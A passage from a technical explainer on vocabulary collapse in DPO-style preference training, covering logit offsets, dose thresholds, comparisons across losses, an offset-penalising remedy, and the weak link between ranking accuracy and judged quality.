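In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had found a similar shift in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-family model trained with DPO. The shifts for individual prompts had cosines in the high 0.9s with their mean, and subtracting the mean direction brought the model's behaviour close to how it was before DPO. A shared shift is therefore not a fault in itself. In a control run by Li and colleagues, SFT alone also produced an offset, of length 56, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4.

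Interventions show that the offset causes the collapse. When the researchers added the offset from a collapsed run to an untrained base model, the same token dominated its output on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of equal length did not have this effect. Removing the part of the offset that pointed at this token only made the model collapse onto a different token. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of the collapsed Llama-2 model reduced its degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100 per cent to none. The model then continued text normally but still did not answer in the required format.

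### Why the loss barely reacts

Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each consist of one ordinary token. In both contexts, two ordinary tokens have probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. A stray token has a probability of 0.00000001 in the preferred response's context and 0.00000002 in the rejected one's. The offset raises the stray token's logit by the same amount in both contexts and leaves the other logits unchanged. The last two columns refer to the preferred response's context.

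| Rise in the stray token's logit | Preferred response (nats) | Rejected response (nats) | Change in the gap (nats) | Stray token's probability | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.97 |
| 15 | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | 0.03 | 1.14 |
| 18 | −0.50 | −0.84 | +0.33 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| 20 | −1.77 | −2.37 | +0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 30 | −11.58 | −12.27 | +0.69 | 0.99999 | 0.0002 |

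Both responses end up more than 11 nats less probable, while the gap between them even improves slightly, by 0.69.

Measurements show a similar cancellation. When Li and colleagues added the offset from a collapsed UltraFeedback run to the base Llama-2 model, preferred responses lost 14.5 nats per token and rejected ones lost 15.2. In the driving run, the drops were 65.1 and 65.2 nats. Across four collapsed runs, the gap in an average list moved by 0.2 to 2.7 nats per token. The cancellation is inexact because the softmax is nonlinear and each context has its own probabilities.

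Near-cancellation explains why little holds the offset back, but not why it grows. Part of the answer is that both responses share the model's parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small DPO step does to each response. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the changes are proportional to

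- preferred response: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l
- rejected response: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

With squared lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 4. The gap widens by 3 even though both responses become less likely.

In a 2024 study using Reddit summaries, DPO and IPO both lowered the probability of both responses, while SLiC-HF's extra likelihood term raised that of the preferred one. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Saini, Tang and colleagues reduced the alignment between the two responses' gradients by leaving very common tokens out of the DPO score. In Anthropic's dialogue data, 69 token types made up 86 per cent of the token occurrences that the two responses shared. Neither study tested whether weaker gradient alignment prevents vocabulary collapse.

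### When one token overtakes the rest

The stray token takes over only when it rises by more than its initial gap to the token the base model would have chosen. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the rise to this gap the dose. In the preferred context above, the gap is 17.9 nats, so a rise of 15 gives a dose of 0.84 and a rise of 20 gives 1.12. Entropy peaks near a dose of one, where probability is split between the stray token and the ordinary ones, and collapses at higher doses. By this calculation, a rise in entropy could precede this kind of failure, though the study did not measure entropy.

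In one test, a quarter of the trained offset did not make the stray token the most likely one, but half did at nearly all positions. The threshold also held in 510 snapshots of training runs, where no token was the most likely at a majority of positions while its median dose was below one. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee collapse, however. In Llama-3.2-3B, the common fragment "e" reached a median dose of 2.75 but was the most likely token at only 29 per cent of positions, because the part of the shift that varies between positions can work against the offset.

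The tokens in these collapses typically started 17 to 39 nats behind the most likely token, whereas squeezing, as Ren and Sutherland describe it, moves probability to tokens that were already likely. Many of the collapse tokens were rare and had unusually long vectors, which give a larger dot product with the same offset. On UltraFeedback, however, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf".

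### Demand and dose across losses

How far the offset grows depends partly on how large a gap the loss trains the model to produce. The gradient of a logistic loss never reaches zero, so Li and colleagues set a cutoff where the scaled gap reaches 5 and the gradient weight is about 1 per cent of its initial value. They call the gap per token at that point the loss's demand. It is 5/β for averaged log-probabilities and 5/β divided by the response length for summed ones. SimPO's target margin γ adds γ/β, so β = 2.5 and γ = 1 give a demand of 2.4 nats.

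The models were trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs with several losses. The table's rows are for Llama-2-7B, starting from its base model, except the two marked SFT, which are for Llama-3-8B after SFT. Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Loss | Budget | Demand (nats per token) | Dose | Released probability on one token | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
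|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logistic, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO after SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO after SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 2.7% | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
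| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

The reference model barely changed the dose. Summing log-probabilities over the response protected DPO more, because it spreads the required gap over an average of 182 tokens.

SimPO at the base budget failed differently, spreading the released probability deep into the vocabulary and producing strings of unrelated words. Counting repetitions does not detect this failure. It resembles the leaking distribution described at the start, where the tail gains probability, rather than a collapse onto one token. Adding only SimPO's offset to the base model did not reproduce the damage, so the shared shift does not explain it.

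Li and colleagues tested only logistic losses and their extension to lists. They mention IPO but did not train with it, so there are no measured doses for IPO's squared loss or for the hinge loss. Those doses can't be inferred from the losses' stopping points, because demand did not determine the dose even among logistic losses. Li and colleagues also lowered DPO's β to 0.0003, which raises its demand to about 92 nats per token, yet no run with summed scores reached a dose of one. Their conclusion that low demand protects DPO therefore holds at its usual β, but summing seems to give some further protection. A future test of IPO would have to state which version it used, because Yuan and colleagues note that Hugging Face's library averages IPO's log-probabilities over tokens, unlike the original loss.

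### Hiding and penalising the offset

The remedy in *ECHO* has two parts. The first, centring, subtracts the current offset from the hidden states before computing the ranking loss on rejected responses, so pointing the offset at one token no longer lowers their scores. Training can still move the offset, because the gradient treats the subtracted vector as a constant. The second part penalises the offset's length, the largest logit increases it causes, or both. On the driving lists, *ECHO* also keeps an SFT term on the preferred response.

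None of the four base models tested with the recipe collapsed. Three were trained at three times the base budget, and Mistral-7B was trained at the base budget, where it collapses without the recipe. The table compares Llama-2 with and without the recipe after 1,512 steps. DPO-Positive is a DPO variant that adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference probability, and N-DPO is the method from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*.

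| Method | Released probability on one token | Degenerate samples | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset control with an SFT term | 20% | 6–12% | 95% |
| SFT term only | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% | 96% |

N-DPO keeps the sum of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities near its reference value. If both start at 0.3, the rejected one can fall to zero without penalty as long as the preferred one rises to 0.6. This may be why N-DPO did not prevent the collapse. With the SFT term alone, the stray token became dominant only after the desired answer ended, so few samples looked degenerate.

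The recipe's benefit to text quality is less clear. On UltraFeedback, it won 65 per cent of comparisons with the base model when the SFT term had a weight of 1, and 52 per cent at a weight of 0.1. Centring with one penalty and no SFT term won only 17 per cent, while the SFT term alone won 64 per cent. Offset control kept probability from concentrating on one token, but most of the measured quality came from the SFT term.

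The recipe also failed at six times the base budget, which the researchers tried only on two OLMo models. There, the part of the shift that varies between positions moved probability to stray tokens instead. Penalising that part as well solved the problem in OLMo-3 but not in OLMo-2.

### Ranking accuracy against an outside judge

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce worse text. The rank correlation between held-out pairwise accuracy and win rate over the base model was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge and −0.79 with a second reward model, ArmoRM.

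Most of this correlation comes from a contrast between two groups. The six runs that used DPO or an SFT term ranked 63 to 66 per cent of pairs correctly and won 52 to 68 per cent of comparisons. The other eleven ranked 67 to 76 per cent correctly and won 6 to 26 per cent. Within those eleven, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3. The result is good evidence that ranking accuracy can't be used to choose between losses, and weaker evidence that each gain in accuracy lowers quality. *SimPO* (2024) varied the target margin within one loss and found that a larger margin kept raising accuracy, while the win rate rose and then fell.

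The share of released probability that stayed among the base model's ten most likely tokens was a better sign, correlating at +0.74 and +0.87 with the two judges' win rates. Li and colleagues also propose monitoring which tokens the offset raises most. In seven of nine lineages, the token that later took over was among the eight tokens it raised most up to 1,200 steps beforehand. They identified these warnings only after the runs had finished and have not yet used them to stop a run.
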